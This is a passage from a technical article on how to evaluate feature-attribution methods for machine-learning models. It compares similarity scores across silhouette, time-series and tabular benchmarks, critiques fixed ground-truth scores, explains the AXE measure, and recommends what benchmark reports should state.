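The training images in the original birds dataset include birds with missing parts, so that the altered images are not off-support. In the tables, lowering a value by one step gives another value on the same grid.

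The three models' classification F1 scores were 0.89 on the silhouettes, 0.63 on the time series and 0.98 on the tables. The correct attribution scores for the time series are still valid despite the low F1 score, because they describe what the model does whether or not its predictions are right. A planted-signal benchmark could not use this model, because it relies on high accuracy as evidence that a model uses the planted signal.

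The main measure, similarity, rescales the attribution and the correct scores so that each adds up to 1, then sums the smaller of the two values for every feature. A perfect match scores 1. The nine methods, counting two versions of T-SHAP separately, had these average scores:

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
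| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |
| T-SHAP, sliding window | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently faithful. Some of the low scores reflect how they ran the methods. They ran KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature combinations, with only 25 samples for the images and tables. For the time series, it treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature, although the correct scores are for whole body parts.

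The silhouette test has a similar mismatch, because it assigns every pixel in a part the same correct score, even if the network recognises a wing by its tip alone.

### A removal test favours removal methods

The gradient's near-perfect score on the tables follows almost directly from how the correct scores are defined. Lowering a feature by 0.01 changes the output by about 0.01 times the slope, and the rescaling removes the factor of 0.01. The other methods measure different things. Integrated Gradients, for instance, compared the input with a row of zeros.

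The labelling rule for the tables shows how far the answers can differ. It gives a row the label 1 if

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6$$

Suppose that a model returned the sum on the left. For the input (1, 0.5, 0.5), the effects are:

| Feature | Effect of one step down | Share | Effect of setting to zero | Share |
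|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.00006 | 1% | 0.50 | 65% |
| $x_2$ | 0.00280 | 66% | 0.18 | 23% |
| $x_3$ | 0.00140 | 33% | 0.09 | 12% |

The first feature contributes most of the output, but lowering it by one step barely changes the output because the sine curve is flat at its peak. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would return exactly the values in the fourth column. The similarity with the one-step scores would be 0.36 for Integrated Gradients and 0.99 for the gradient, even though both methods would have described the model correctly.

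Removing one part at a time also works badly when parts are redundant. If a network can recognise a species from either the beak or the wings, both get a ground-truth score of zero, as in the max model, and a Shapley attribution that divides the credit between them counts as wrong. Training on birds with missing parts keeps the altered images within the training distribution, but it may also make this redundancy more common, because the network learns to recognise a species from whichever parts remain. Removing pairs of parts would reveal the redundancy but require more runs of the model.

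### Scoring explanations without a fixed answer

Rawal and colleagues prove a more general version of this objection. Many evaluation measures alter an input slightly and check how well the attribution predicts the change in output. For any such measure, one can define an attribution method that returns whichever scores best predict those changes, and by definition this method performs best on that measure. With normally distributed noise and squared error, this method is LIME. As the noise becomes very small, it becomes the gradient.

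They illustrate their objection to fixed correct scores with a linear model whose weights, 0.7 and 0.3, serve as the correct scores for every input. Measures that compare only ranks and signs give the same result to every attribution in which both scores are positive and the first is larger. The result would also be the same if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, which make the second feature nearly irrelevant, or 0.99 and 0.98, which make it nearly as important as the first.

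Besides model relativism, Rawal and colleagues propose two other principles. Local contextualisation means that a measure should not always prefer the same explanation when the input changes. On-manifold evaluation means that a model's behaviour on inputs outside the data should not affect the score. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues calculate new correct scores for every model and input, so their scores already satisfy model relativism and local contextualisation. The case against fixed answers therefore applies to planted masks and constant weights, but not to ground truth in general.

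Their alternative, AXE, measures whether the features that an attribution ranks highest help to predict the model's output. For each input, it works as follows:

1. Select the $n$ features with the largest absolute scores.
2. Find the $k$ most similar cases in the dataset, comparing only those features.
3. Predict the model's output for the input from its outputs for those cases.
4. Check whether the prediction is correct.

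The final score is the share of correct predictions. Suppose the data form four clusters, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 whenever $x_1$ is positive. An explanation that attributes the output to $x_1$ scores about 1, because cases with similar values of $x_1$ get the same output, while one that attributes it to $x_2$ scores about 0.5.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on lending and criminal justice models built so that LIME or SHAP explanations would hide their discrimination. The models based their decisions on a protected attribute such as sex or race when given real data, but on a harmless feature when given the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP creates. In all ten tests, AXE gave a higher score to explanations that named the protected attribute (0.955 to 1.000) than to those that named a harmless feature (0.680 to 0.765). Two measures that alter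 the inputs gave the wrong result in three and seven of the ten tests.

This is an advantage for an auditor, but AXE still depends on a choice of definition. It counts a feature as important if the feature carries information about the model's output within the data, much as conditional attribution does. If a dataset contains two identical columns and the model uses only the first, an explanation that names the second gets the same score as one that names the first. The deception would therefore have worked if the decoy had been a copy of the protected attribute.

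AXE can also miss features that matter only in combination. If a model returns $a$ XOR $b$, $a$ alone predicts its output no better than an irrelevant feature does, although $a$ and $b$ together predict it perfectly.

On-manifold evaluation also limits model relativism. Like conditional attribution, AXE cannot distinguish two models that agree on all the data. In their follow-up, Rawal and colleagues use AXE to distinguish models that predict equally well, which can work only if the models disagree on some cases.

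The argument about winning by definition applies here too, since a method that searched for the features with the best AXE score would beat every other method. That method would be sensible for someone who wants to predict a model's decisions, which is the purpose Rawal and colleagues have in mind. But an engineer who wants to know which of two sensors would harm the model's predictions more if it failed needs a different method.

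### What a benchmark report should state

A reader can interpret a benchmark score only if the report states which ground truth the benchmark uses, how it defines reliance, and what evidence connects the two.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues could briefly state alongside their tables that the ground truth is the trained network's behaviour, and that reliance means the change in output when one feature falls by 0.01 and the others stay the same. They could add that they measured this change directly, on inputs from the same grid as the training data. Readers would then expect the gradient to do well and would not take Integrated Gradients' lower score as a sign that it is unfaithful.

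A planted-signal benchmark needs more evidence because its mask comes from the data. If the report presents the mask as what the model relies on, it should give the model's accuracy, the best accuracy a separate model reaches without the masked features, and how changing the features inside and outside the mask affects the original model. It should also give evidence for any other assumptions behind its overlap score. Without this evidence, the report can still describe how well the model and the attribution method together recover the planted signal.

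The definition should be specific enough for someone else to recalculate the correct scores. It has to state the baseline or replacement values, whether the features change one at a time or in groups, whether the scores keep their signs, and whether they explain a probability or the raw score behind it. The report can still include a method designed to calculate something else, but should list its results separately and not rank it as less faithful.
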